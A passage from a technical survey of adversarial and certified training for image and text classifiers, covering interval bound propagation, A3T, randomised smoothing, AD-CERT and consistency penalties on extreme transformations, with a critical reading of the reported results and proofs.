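Some combinations lowered accuracy. For example, adding distortions to RandAugment reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.6% to 70.1%. Luo and colleagues also did not test random distortions or random recolouring for comparison, so we cannot tell whether the gains came from using the gradient or simply from the new kind of alteration. They did not measure robust accuracy either.

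The size of the distortion matrix is another obstacle, because it has one row and one column for every pixel. A 224-by-224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so its matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes about 10 gigabytes to store at four bytes each. Recolouring needs a separate matrix for every image, although a program can compute each one once in advance and keep only its most important part.

### Moving the search offline

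*The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves the search out of the training loop. Its Universal Adversarial Augmenter is a second network that generates a perturbation from an image in one forward pass. The program limits each pixel's change to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual 8/255.

The generator learns to raise a classifier's loss. The program gives the classifier new random parameters at the start of each pass through the data and keeps them fixed during that pass. This prevents the generator from specialising in one set of parameters, but it also means that the generator trains only against untrained classifiers. After ten passes, the program freezes the generator and uses it to alter images while training a new classifier.

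Freezing the generator changes the training problem, because the same image then always gets the same perturbation, even after the classifier has learned to withstand it. The method is ordinary data augmentation with a learned transformation, which Wang, Li and colleagues combine with random alterations.

They compared it with PGD training on CIFAR-10, using the same network and a single graphics processor. RandomErasing overwrites a random patch of the image, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the image.

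| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one gradient-sign step | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 78.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% | 10 h 43 min |
| Generator, RandomErasing and AugMix | 92.3% | 54.6% | 48.8% | 6 h 59 min |
| Generator and RandAugment | 91.4% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 2 h 2 min |

The clean accuracy is high and the time savings are large, but the robustness figures are doubtful. PGD is a stronger search than a single step, so the PGD-trained network should not score 19 points higher under PGD. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute its high PGD score to training on the same search, but that does not explain why the weaker search did more damage. They also report the PGD score for the generator with RandomErasing and AugMix as 48.8% in some places and 51.2% in another.

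Other results also suggest that the searches were too weak. A ResNet-18 without the generator scored 20.9% under PGD, whereas ordinary networks in other studies scored close to zero. Softening the training labels, so that the correct class gets slightly less than 100%, raised RandAugment's accuracy under the gradient-sign method from 6.4% to 43.5%, without any training on adversarial perturbations. Softer labels may have made the gradients less useful to the search instead of making the network robust. Wang, Li and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack, which could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

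### The best robust accuracy so far

The most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, introduced by Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024, still relies on a ten-step PGD search during training. It has 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks it first on RobustBench. Bunzel (July 2026) ranks the MeanSparse version first, but only by its AutoAttack score.

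The network has 366 million parameters. It trained on 500 million samples, equal to 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. About one in eight samples was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest were synthetic, drawn from 300 million different pictures made by three image generators. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs.

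Size alone does not explain the result. The previous leading method reached 70.69% with a network of 267 million parameters. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with 79 million parameters by training on more images.

They also estimated how much more computation could improve the method's robust accuracy. Their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the same altered images, partly because some perturbations of this size change what the picture shows. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about 700 million times as many as the record network used. They conclude that progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

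Robust networks usually score well below the record. Bunzel's 98 CIFAR-10 models average 53.4% robust accuracy and 87.5% clean accuracy. On average, their clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar design.

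## Can a bound over the whole set replace the search?

A search tries only some members of the transformation set, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. A bound covers every member at once, including those nobody has listed, and errs in the other direction:

$$\text{loss found by a search} \;\le\; \max_{a\in A} L(\theta, a(x), y) \;\le\; \text{bound over all of } A$$

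Adversarial training lowers the left side, and *certified training* lowers the right side. A low enough bound proves that no transformation in A changes the model's answer, but a high bound may only mean that the calculation was loose. A search can prove that the model is not robust by finding one transformation that changes its answer, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the model is robust.

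*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a failure that a strong search missed. The researchers ran PGD for 200 steps from ten random starts on an image of an 8, with ε = 0.1, and the small network still classified the worst perturbed image PGD found as an 8. An exhaustive search found a perturbed image in the same ball that the network classified as a 2.

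*Certified accuracy* is the share of test examples for which a program proves that the answer is correct under every transformation in A. The share of examples that are actually correct under every transformation in A lies between certified accuracy and the robust accuracy measured by a search.

### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest way to compute a bound is *interval bound propagation*. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs by 2 and −1 and adds the results. If the first input lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second in [0.4, 0.6], then for every such pair the output is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 and at most 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8.

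For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the program stores the midpoint μ and half-width r of each interval and computes

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the midpoint is 1.5 and the half-width is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A ReLU unit never decreases when its input increases, so the program only has to apply it to both ends of the interval. For example, [−0.5, 0.8] becomes [0, 0.8]. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, however many members the set has.

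The last layer gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. To bound the loss, the program combines the lowest possible score of the correct class with the highest possible scores of the others. If the correct class scores between 1.2 and 1.8 and the only other class scores between 0.2 and 0.8, the correct class leads by at least 0.4. The cross-entropy loss is then at most 0.513, and the answer is correct for every input in the set.

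### Why the intervals become too wide

Interval propagation gives the exact range of a single linear unit, but it overestimates the range when a later layer combines units that depend on the same inputs. In the example, a second unit that sums the two inputs would lie between 1.3 and 1.7. If the next layer subtracts this unit from the first, interval propagation gives a range from 1.2 − 1.7 = −0.5 to 1.8 − 1.3 = 0.5.

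The true range is only −0.3 to 0.3. If the inputs are x₁ and x₂, the difference is (2x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = x₁ − 2x₂. The first unit reaches 1.8 only when x₁ is 1.1, and the second falls to 1.3 only when x₁ is 0.9. x₁ cannot have both values at once, but the separate intervals omit this constraint.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, express the loss of information as a formula. For two linear layers and inputs that may each change by ε, the half-widths are

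$$\text{exact: } |W_2W_1|\,\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{intervals: } |W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon$$

with ε here standing for a vector whose entries all equal ε. Multiplying the matrices first lets positive and negative terms cancel, while taking absolute values first prevents this. In the example, the ratio of the exact width to the interval width is 0.6. Mao and colleagues prove that in linear networks with random starting weights, this ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. If each extra layer multiplied it by 0.6, the interval after ten of them would be about 165 times too wide.

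Training on the bound changes the weights to reduce cancellation, which narrows the intervals. But exact intervals greatly restrict the weights. Mao and colleagues show that in a network with two linear layers, ten inputs and ten outputs, exact intervals leave only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix free. They suggest that this restriction explains the low clean accuracy of networks trained on interval bounds.

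### A3T searches some edits and bounds the others

Intervals suit some text edits better than others. Replacing a character leaves the others in place, but deleting one shifts all the later characters, so a bound that treats each position separately becomes very loose. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide the edits into two groups in a method called A3T (augmented abstract adversarial training).

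One approach first defines a small language for describing the allowed edits. Each kind of edit has a pattern that determines where it applies, a rule that lists the possible replacements, and a limit on how often it can be used. Edits cannot overlap. Suppose one edit replaces "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another swaps two neighbouring vowels, and each can be used at most once. "This house is nice" then has six versions, including the original, because "nice" can stay or be replaced by either word, and "house" can stay or become "huose".

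Someone then assigns each kind of edit to the search or to the bound. In the experiments, the program searched over swaps, insertions, deletions and duplicated words, and bounded replacements by a neighbouring key or a synonym. For each training text, it does the following:

1. Search the first group of edits and keep the two texts with the highest loss.
2. Around each of them, construct a region that contains every text reachable through the second group.
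3. Pass intervals for each region through the network to bound the loss.
4. Train on the higher of the two bounds, together with the loss on the original text.

The resulting loss can be above or below the true worst case, because the search may miss a bad deletion while the bound overestimates the effect of replacements.

To construct the region in step 2, the program treats each text as a point, with a list of numbers for every character or word. Suppose "ab" is at (0, 0), replacing "a" with "z" moves it to (1, 0), and replacing "b" with "g" moves it to (0, 1). Making both replacements gives (1, 1), which lies outside the triangle formed by the other three points. The program therefore enlarges the triangle. If at most δ edits are allowed and xᵢ is a text with one edit, it moves each xᵢ to

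$$v_i = x + \delta\,(x_i - x)$$

and takes the *convex hull* of x and all the vᵢ, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them. With δ = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and (1, 1) lies on the edge between the last two. The program only has to list the texts with a single edit, even though the region contains all the combinations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this always works for edits that preserve the length of the text. Because edits cannot overlap, a text y with k edits differs from x by the sum of k separate changes. If v₁ to v_k are the corners for these changes, then

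$$y = \Big(1-\frac{k}{\delta}\Big)x + \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j$$

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so y is in the hull. With several kinds of edit, δ is the sum of their limits.

The hull also restricts how many edits can act together. A convolutional unit in the character model for news articles reads ten characters. If each replacement could raise the unit's output by 0.1, separate intervals for the ten characters would allow an increase of 1.0, but the hull for two edits allows only 0.2. To get this tighter bound, the program has to pass the hull through the first layer before converting it to intervals, which requires the first layer to be linear.

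### What A3T achieved

The experiments used sets small enough to enumerate in testing. AG News contains articles on four topics, and SST2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews. The table covers swaps of neighbouring characters combined with replacements of a character with one next to it on the keyboard. On AG News, the program could make up to two of each edit within the first 35 characters, and on SST2 it could make at most one of each, anywhere in the text. Gradient-guided training uses HotFlip, which estimates the effect of each edit from a single forward and backward pass.

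| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, exhaustive | SST2, clean | SST2, exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.5% | 60.1% | 77.0% | 23.0% |
| Random edits | 87.5% | 68.2% | 75.6% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 86.6% | 84.9% | 71.4% | 34.8% |
| A3T, enumerating the searched edits | 86.9% | 86.8% | 70.2% | 48.7% |
| Bounding alone | not given | 86.9% | 58.8% | 47.0% |

On AG News, the edits barely reduced accuracy for A3T or for bounding alone, and gradient-guided training was only two points behind. The differences are larger on SST2, where a search also greatly overstated robustness. The network trained on gradient-guided edits had 63.9% accuracy when HotFlip chose the test edits, but only 34.8% when the program tried them all.

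Bounding alone cut clean accuracy on SST2 to 58.8%. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 50% on both clean and exhaustive accuracy, which is higher than the exhaustive accuracy of every method in the table. A3T improves on bounding alone mainly by keeping clean accuracy at 70.2%.

The SST2 result for A3T may also contain a misprint. Zhang and colleagues report exhaustive accuracies of 48.7% for A3T and 23.0% for normal training, a difference of 25.7 points, but they print the gain as 15.7. An accuracy of 38.7% for A3T would match both that printed gain and their reported average gains over the other methods across all nine sets of edits. If 38.7% is correct, bounding alone beat A3T on this measure by more than eight points.

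The case for combining search and bounds is stronger for edits that change a text's length, where Zhang and colleagues could not use bounding alone. On SST2, with one insertion and one replacement, exhaustive accuracy was 24.4% after normal training, 33.4% after gradient-guided training and 55.2% after A3T. This version of A3T enumerates the searched edits during training, so it becomes impractical when there are many. A3T reached 44.7% when it used HotFlip for the search instead.

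### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds require access to every layer of a network. *Randomised smoothing*, the method behind the classifiers described earlier that vote over many noisy copies of an image, needs only the network's answers. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extend this from pixel noise to transformations with adjustable settings, such as rotations. Suppose the random angles follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common answer has a probability of at least p and every other answer at most q, the vote gives the same result after any rotation smaller than

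$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 30 degrees, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, r is about 38 degrees. Rotating the image beforehand only shifts the bell curve of angles, and a small shift cannot move enough probability to another answer to change the vote. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates p and q from a sample. It holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99%.

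The formula assumes that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the sum of their angles. This fails for digital images because rotation blends neighbouring pixels, losing detail that rotating back does not restore. Fischer and colleagues bounded this error and added pixel noise in a second vote to make the answer insensitive to the error. On Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version of ImageNet, they certified 50% of test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. However, they estimated the error for these large images from ten random angles, so the guarantee formally covers only random rotations.

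Li and colleagues replaced that estimate with a true bound, using the *TSS* method described earlier. For rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10, they certified 63.6% of test images. Interval propagation certified none, and a method with tighter linear bounds certified 10.6%. A random search reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 69.2%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 63.6% and 69.2%. On ImageNet, they certified 30.4%, but clean accuracy was 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network.

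Smoothing provides the guarantee when the classifier is used, but not a worst-case loss for training. Li and colleagues trained their networks on randomly transformed images with a penalty for inconsistent answers. For text, *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies answers against insertions, deletions and substitutions by voting over copies of the input with random deletions.

### Certified training in 2026

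The leading methods for norm balls now train on a mixture of a search and an interval bound:

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{loss found by a search} \;+\; \alpha\times\text{interval bound}$$

The mixture is no longer guaranteed to exceed the worst-case loss. After training, a slower program provides the proof by dividing the problem into cases and bounding each one. This program can be exact, but its running time may grow exponentially, so researchers usually stop it after 1,000 seconds per image.

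*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which takes the search term from a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network learns to give a perturbed image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean version.

| Data and ε | Intervals alone, clean | Intervals alone, certified | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified |
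|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.5% | 56.0% | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.8% | 19.8% | 40.1% | 28.2% |

The mixture raises certified accuracy a great deal at small ε but hardly at all at 8/255, where Gowal and colleagues had already certified 32.0% in 2018. A specialised network design that limits how fast the outputs can change reaches 40.4% at the same ε.

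Differences between the results of recent methods may come more from tuning than from the methods themselves. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave four methods the same tuning budget of 300 training runs per benchmark. An older method that mixes search and bound reached 30.7% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, more than AD-CERT. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, intervals alone reached 35.4% certified accuracy and 51.0% clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues chose these settings on the test images, as is common in the field, but showed that this inflates the results. When they chose settings on separate images, the results were consistently worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

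At 8/255, the AD-CERT teacher had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within the time limit. The network trained with AD-CERT had 36.7% robust accuracy and 35.8% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is therefore known to within a point, but its clean accuracy was 20 points lower than the teacher's and its robust accuracy about five points lower.

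Both are seven-layer networks, far smaller than the network with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Larger networks may not help certified training as much, because the intervals widen with depth. Mao and colleagues found that wider networks improved certified accuracy but deeper ones did not.

Networks trained on tighter bounds usually do worse than those trained on plain intervals. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the training problem, which becomes harder and less smooth as the bound tightens. More elaborate bounds are also not always tighter. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests text models that read one word after another, with synonym replacements as the allowed edits. In two training runs of one such model, Mamba, intervals certified 46% and 51% of the texts, while CROWN-IBP, which adds linear bounds to the intervals,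 certified 9% in both.

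## Can a few extreme transformations stand in for the rest?

Searches and bounds both have to account for the whole transformation set. In *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) instead propose training on two extreme transformations, such as no rotation and the largest rotation, and penalising the network for giving different outputs on the two. The 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, the source of the earlier test with five rotations, is a revised version of this work.

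### What adversarial training has to compute

The argument starts from a bound on robust risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the n training examples, a trained classifier h satisfies

$$R_A(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}\mathbb{1}[h(a(x_i))\neq y_i] \;+\; \phi$$

The first term is the worst training error, the share of training examples that h mislabels under at least one transformation in A. The term φ allows for the difference between the training examples and new ones. If training chooses among N classifiers, for example,

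$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million classifiers, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, φ is 0.012. If 3% of the training examples fail under some transformation, the robust risk is then at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Counting classifiers does not work for neural networks, which need a finer measure of complexity. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, φ would be 13.6, which makes the bound useless because risk cannot exceed 1.

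Adversarial training is meant to reduce the first term. Wang and colleagues object that it does not explicitly train the network to be invariant, that is, to give the same output when the image is transformed. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on an upright digit and 0.60 on a rotated copy. Adversarial training would adjust the network to lower the loss on the rotated copy, but without comparing the two outputs.

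They also object that adversarial training assumes a program can enumerate A, because otherwise nobody can compute the first term. Strictly, the bound requires only the exact worst case, which a formula gives for a linear classifier. But no practical method finds it reliably for a neural network when A is large.

If the search misses failures, the formula gives a figure below the correct bound. Suppose 8% of the training examples fail under some transformation, but the search finds failures for only 3%. The formula then gives 4.2% instead of 9.2%. Bounding the network's outputs over the whole set of transformations would keep the inequality valid, because this method can only overestimate the failures.

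### Training on two extremes

Let a⁻ and a⁺ be the two extreme transformations. In the experiments, a⁻ leaves the image unchanged, and a⁺ is, for example, a rotation by 60 degrees. In essence, the program minimises

$$L(\theta, a^-(x), y) + L(\theta, a^+(x), y) + \lambda\,\big\|z(a^-(x)) - z(a^+(x))\big\|_2^2$$

where z lists the scores that the network gives the classes before it converts them to probabilities. The last term is a *consistency penalty*. If a network gives two classes the scores 3 and 1 on the upright image and 2 and 1.5 on the rotated one, both answers are the same, but the penalty is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 times λ.

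Wang and colleagues point out that a very large weight λ pushes the network towards giving every image the same scores, which are perfectly consistent but useless.

Training on both extremes takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, however many transformations lie between them. Enumerating the grid of 775 rotations and shifts takes 388 times as much.

### The six assumptions

Wang and colleagues support the method with a second bound, which rests on six assumptions. Two are routine: every transformation must preserve the label and keep independent examples independent, and the data must meet the usual conditions for φ, chiefly that examples are drawn independently from one source.

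A stronger assumption is that the transformed data on which the model does worst are the same for the training set as for the source of the data. Wang and colleagues concede that this appears very strong, but infer from the success of adversarial training that it may be weaker in practice. The first bound does not need this assumption, because whether a classifier fails on an example under some transformation is a yes-or-no outcome. These outcomes are independent across examples, so the standard argument applies directly.

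They also assume that the model's output on a transformed copy is closer to its output on the original than to its output on any other example. They checked this on 1,000 MNIST digits rotated by 60 degrees. The assumption held for 0.5% of the digits with an ordinary network, 15.2% with a network trained on augmented data, and 99.9% with one trained on worst cases with a consistency penalty. When half of the digits were 15-degree rotations of the other half, the figure for the network trained on worst cases fell to 71.1%.

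This assumption makes it possible to replace the Wasserstein distance, which is hard to compute, with the total change when each image's output is paired with that of its own copy. The Wasserstein distance is the least total change needed to turn one collection of outputs into another, when any output may pair with any other. Pairing each image with its own copy is one of the possible pairings, so its total is at least as large. An upper bound therefore stays valid even when the assumption fails, though it becomes looser.

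Another assumption is that whenever a transformation changes the model's answer, the probability of the correct class falls by a factor of at least e, about 2.7. For an ordinary network, more than 74% of 50,000 samples met this condition, but that count includes samples for which the model's answer never changes, which meet it automatically.

The same assumption requires the correct class to have a probability of at least 1 under every transformation. Only a model that is always certain of the correct answer meets this, and such a model has no errors to bound. The proof needs this requirement because the logarithm of a probability p changes at a rate of 1/p, which is at most 1 only when p is at least 1. If probabilities could fall to 0.1, the distances in the bound would have to be multiplied by ten. The 2022 version by Wang and colleagues keeps the requirement.

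The last assumption justifies using the extremes. It holds if no two transformations in A produce collections of outputs further apart than those of a⁻ and a⁺. Whoever picks the extremes relies on intuition or knowledge of the subject, but the condition concerns the network's outputs. A rotation by 60 degrees, though the largest change to the image, may not change the network's answer the most.

### The resulting bound and where it fails

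Let f(x) be the network's probabilities for the classes, and let r̂(a) be the training error when every example undergoes transformation a. Wang and colleagues first bound the robust risk by the ordinary training error plus the distance between the outputs on the originals and on their worst copies. They then replace that distance with the one between the extremes:

$$R_A(h) \;\le\; \frac{\hat r(a^-) + \hat r(a^+)}{2} \;+\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f(a^+(x_i)) - f(a^-(x_i))\big\|_1 \;+\; \phi$$

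They also assume that the training error of some transformation in A equals the average in the first term. Every term on the right-hand side except φ depends only on the two extreme transformations, so there is no need to search A.

As printed, the bound is nearly always useless because it sums the distances over all the examples without dividing by n. If the outputs on 60,000 digits differ by 0.001 on average, the sum is 60, but robust risk cannot exceed 1. The 2022 version by Wang and colleagues doesn't divide by n either. Both proofs start with a factor of 1/n and drop it partway through, so the intended term is probably the average distance, which is 0.001 in this example.

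Even with the average, the argument fails if the model makes errors between the two ends of the range. Suppose there are two classes and every image has a loss of 0.1 at 0 degrees, 1.2 at 30 degrees and 0.2 at 60 degrees. The correct class then has probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.82. The outputs at 0 and 60 degrees are only 0.17 apart, while those at 0 and 30 degrees are 1.21 apart, so the ends of the range are not the extremes that the assumption requires. Both ends have zero training error, and the formula gives 0.17 plus φ, but the robust risk is 1 because every image is misclassified at 30 degrees. The consistency penalty does not detect these errors because it compares only the two ends.

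The argument can also fail when the extremes are the furthest apart, because the assumption applies the same transformation to every image, whereas robust risk uses the worst one for each. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 at 0 degrees and 0.6 at 60 degrees for every image. At each of ten angles in between, the probability falls to 0.3 for a different tenth of the images and stays at 0.9 for the others. The outputs at the two ends are 0.6 apart, and no other pair of angles is further apart on average. The formula gives 0.6 plus φ, but every image fails at one of the angles, so the robust risk is again 1. This is a realistic concern because images failed in scattered ranges of angles in Engstrom and colleagues' plots.

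The extremes contain the worst case when the loss is a convex function of the transformation's settings, which means that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. This is true of a linear classifier under pixel perturbations, but the extremes are then the more than 10⁹²⁴ corners of the norm ball, and the weights and the label determine which one is worst. For rotations, even a linear classifier's loss need not be convex in the angle, because pixel values do not change in proportion to it. Combining a rotation with two shifts also gives eight corners, which two extremes would not cover.

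### Tests on sets of five or six

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of transformations, consisting of five rotations from 0 to 60 degrees, five levels of fine texture, and six changes of contrast, including negatives. These sets are easy to enumerate, so the shortcut saves little. The rotation set also has only three rotations between the extremes where a failure could occur.

The table compares four methods on rotations. The worst-case methods try all five rotations at every step. The MNIST network is a LeNet, and the CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18 trained without the usual techniques for improving accuracy.

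| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, all five angles | MNIST, invariance score | CIFAR-10, all five angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.2% | 28.9% | 20.6% | 8.7% |
| Extremes | 99.0% | 93.6% | 58.3% | 44.0% |
| Extremes with penalty | 99.3% | 95.3% | 65.4% | 51.7% |
| Worst case | 94.7% | 94.0% | 64.3% | 60.1% |
| Worst case with penalty | 99.4% | 98.8% | 92.9% | 64.9% |

To compute the invariance score, the program pools all the rotated copies of the test images in one class. For each copy, it finds the five copies with the most similar outputs and counts how many come from the same image. Each copy counts as its own neighbour, so the lowest possible score is 20%. The score is an imperfect measure of invariance because it can be low even when rotation hardly changes the outputs. For example, if a network gave nearly identical outputs to every image of a 4, tiny differences would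 determine the nearest neighbours, which could then be copies of other images.

On MNIST, the two extremes alone produced most of the improvement in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, enumeration did much better. The worst-case method led by 16 points without the penalty and by 13 points with it.

Without a penalty, the worst-case method's clean accuracy on MNIST fell to 94.7%, yet its average accuracy over all five angles was 98.3% in a more detailed test. Upright digits were therefore its weakest case, which is strange because a search that includes them should select them as soon as their loss rises. Wang and colleagues report that the search chose the rotations about equally often on CIFAR-10, so the cause is unclear. Part of the penalty's apparent benefit may come from bringing the upright images back into training.

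The same pattern appears in a second CIFAR-10 experiment, which used a larger network and the usual training aids. It tested nine angles, four of which lie outside the range used in training:

| Training | 0° | 30° | 60° | Average, 0° to 60° | Average, 15° to 60° the other way | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.6% | 45.6% | 25.8% | 51.4% | 37.9% | 45.4% |
| Extremes | 81.2% | 59.7% | 79.2% | 72.2% | 39.4% | 57.6% |
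| Extremes with penalty | 84.9% | 74.6% | 82.8% | 80.3% | 49.4% | 66.6% |
| Worst case | 74.7% | 87.8% | 86.3% | 84.6% | 38.2% | 63.9% |
| Worst case with penalty | 87.1% | 88.7% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 49.7% | 71.1% |

Training on the extremes left accuracy about 20 points lower halfway between them, a real case of the interior failure described above. The penalty halved the drop, while both worst-case methods did well at 30 degrees.

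Over all nine angles, training on the extremes with a penalty beat the plain worst-case method, 66.6% to 63.9%. That lead comes entirely from rotations in the opposite direction, which none of the methods trained on. Within the training range, the worst-case method was four points ahead. The penalty added 10 to 12 points to either method on the opposite rotations.

Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption about extremes need only hold sometimes, and they treat the method's good results as evidence for the assumption. In four of six tests in the 2020 version, training on the extremes with a penalty gave higher accuracy over the whole set of transformations than the worst-case method without one. But when both used the penalty, the worst-case method was ahead in five tests, once by only 0.04 points. In the sixth, contrast on CIFAR-10, one table shows a tie at 63.3%, while another shows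 the extremes ahead, 68.7% to 63.3%.

Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for that exception. The search kept selecting images with all pixel values divided by four, which are hard to recognise, so the network got little training on milder changes.

The revised study repeated the comparison with three training runs per method, using only the extremes. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy over the whole set from 77.7% to 83.4% for contrast and from 76.5% to 79.4% for texture. For rotations, accuracy rose only from 49.0% to 51.1%, and the invariance score hardly changed. Wang and colleagues chose the penalty weight by its robust accuracy, which slightly favours the penalised versions.

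The method that worked best also differs from the one in the proof. The bound uses the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, but the experiments penalise squared differences between scores because this gives more useful gradients for training. Accuracy at all five angles on CIFAR-10 was 47.8% with the version from the proof, compared with 51.7% with the squared penalty.

The methods ranked in the same order in larger tests. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 90.8% for an ordinary network, 92.2% for one trained on the extreme transformations with a penalty, and 92.8% for one trained on the worst-case transformations with a penalty. Wang and colleagues recommend the worst-case method in general, and the extreme transformations only when the extra assumptions hold.

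### Consistency penalties over a whole range

*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) provides stronger evidence for the penalty itself. Yang and colleagues drew transformations from a whole range instead of using its extremes, and tested on the same kind of grid of 775 transformations as Engstrom and colleagues. Accuracy was only slightly lower on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in the cases they checked.

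The penalty in this table is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Random transformation | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Random, with penalty | 89.4% | 73.3% | 96.2% | 90.9% |
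| Worst-of-10 | 91.8% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
| Worst-of-10, with penalty | 90.3% | 76.6% | 96.1% | 92.7% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 reduced the errors under grid search by about a fifth on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on SVHN. Penalising squared differences between scores worked about as well, with 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty weight on the test grid, which inflates the results somewhat, but the penalised networks did better than the unpenalised ones over a wide range of weights.

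Training with one random transformation and a penalty did better under grid search than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, on both datasets. It needs no search and takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, far less than worst-of-10. It also beat a network designed to handle rotations and shifts, which reached 71.6% on the CIFAR-10 grid after training with random rotations.

A better search still helped. With another form of the penalty, replacing the ten random draws with five gradient steps raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid from 75.7% to 77.7%. The gain is surprising because gradient search did so poorly in Engstrom and colleagues' tests.

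### When robustness need not cost accuracy

Yang and colleagues also prove that robustness to transformations such as rotations need not reduce clean accuracy. They assume unlimited data and a family of models that includes every invariant function. They also assume that the images divide into separate sets, each containing the naturally occurring versions of one image, and that the label probabilities are the same for every image in a set.

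Under these conditions, a model with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. Suppose an ambiguous digit occurs in two rotated versions, and each is a 4 with probability 0.95 and a 9 with probability 0.05. The best output for both versions is 0.95 for "4". Giving them the same output therefore doesn't raise the average loss, and neither version has a higher loss than the other. If all the versions occur in the data, every model with the lowest ordinary loss must also be invariant.

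The theorem does not cover norm balls, because they overlap. One image can lie in the balls around many others, including some with different labels. The theorem also does not justify training on two extremes, because it requires equal outputs across the whole set.

Practical training with rotations only approximates the theorem's conditions. If photographs naturally tilt by up to 15 degrees either way, rotating an image from one extreme to the other takes 30 degrees. Each image's existing tilt is unknown, so the program has to search 30 degrees in both directions for every image, and it sometimes trains on tilts of 45 degrees, which never occur naturally.

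The results on SVHN, where the photographed numbers naturally vary in angle, fit the theorem. Clean accuracy rose from 95.5% with standard training to 96.0% with worst-of-10 and 96.1% with the penalty. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 92.1% with standard training to 91.8% with worst-of-10 and 90.3% with the penalty, and Yang and colleagues found that it generally declined as the penalty weight grew. But training on both the original images and their worst-of-10 copies, without a penalty, raised clean accuracy to 93.4%, with 68.1% accuracy on the grid.

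## How do the data and computation needed grow with the size of the set?

Training on two extreme transformations takes little computation because it ignores the rest of the set, but it can fail for the same reason. According to learning theory, the number of training examples needed to withstand every transformation in A need not depend on the size of A, and the number of runs of an ordinary learning algorithm can grow with only the square of the logarithm of that size. But a program that lists all the transformed examples does work at least proportional to the size of A.

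### PAC learning and VC dimension

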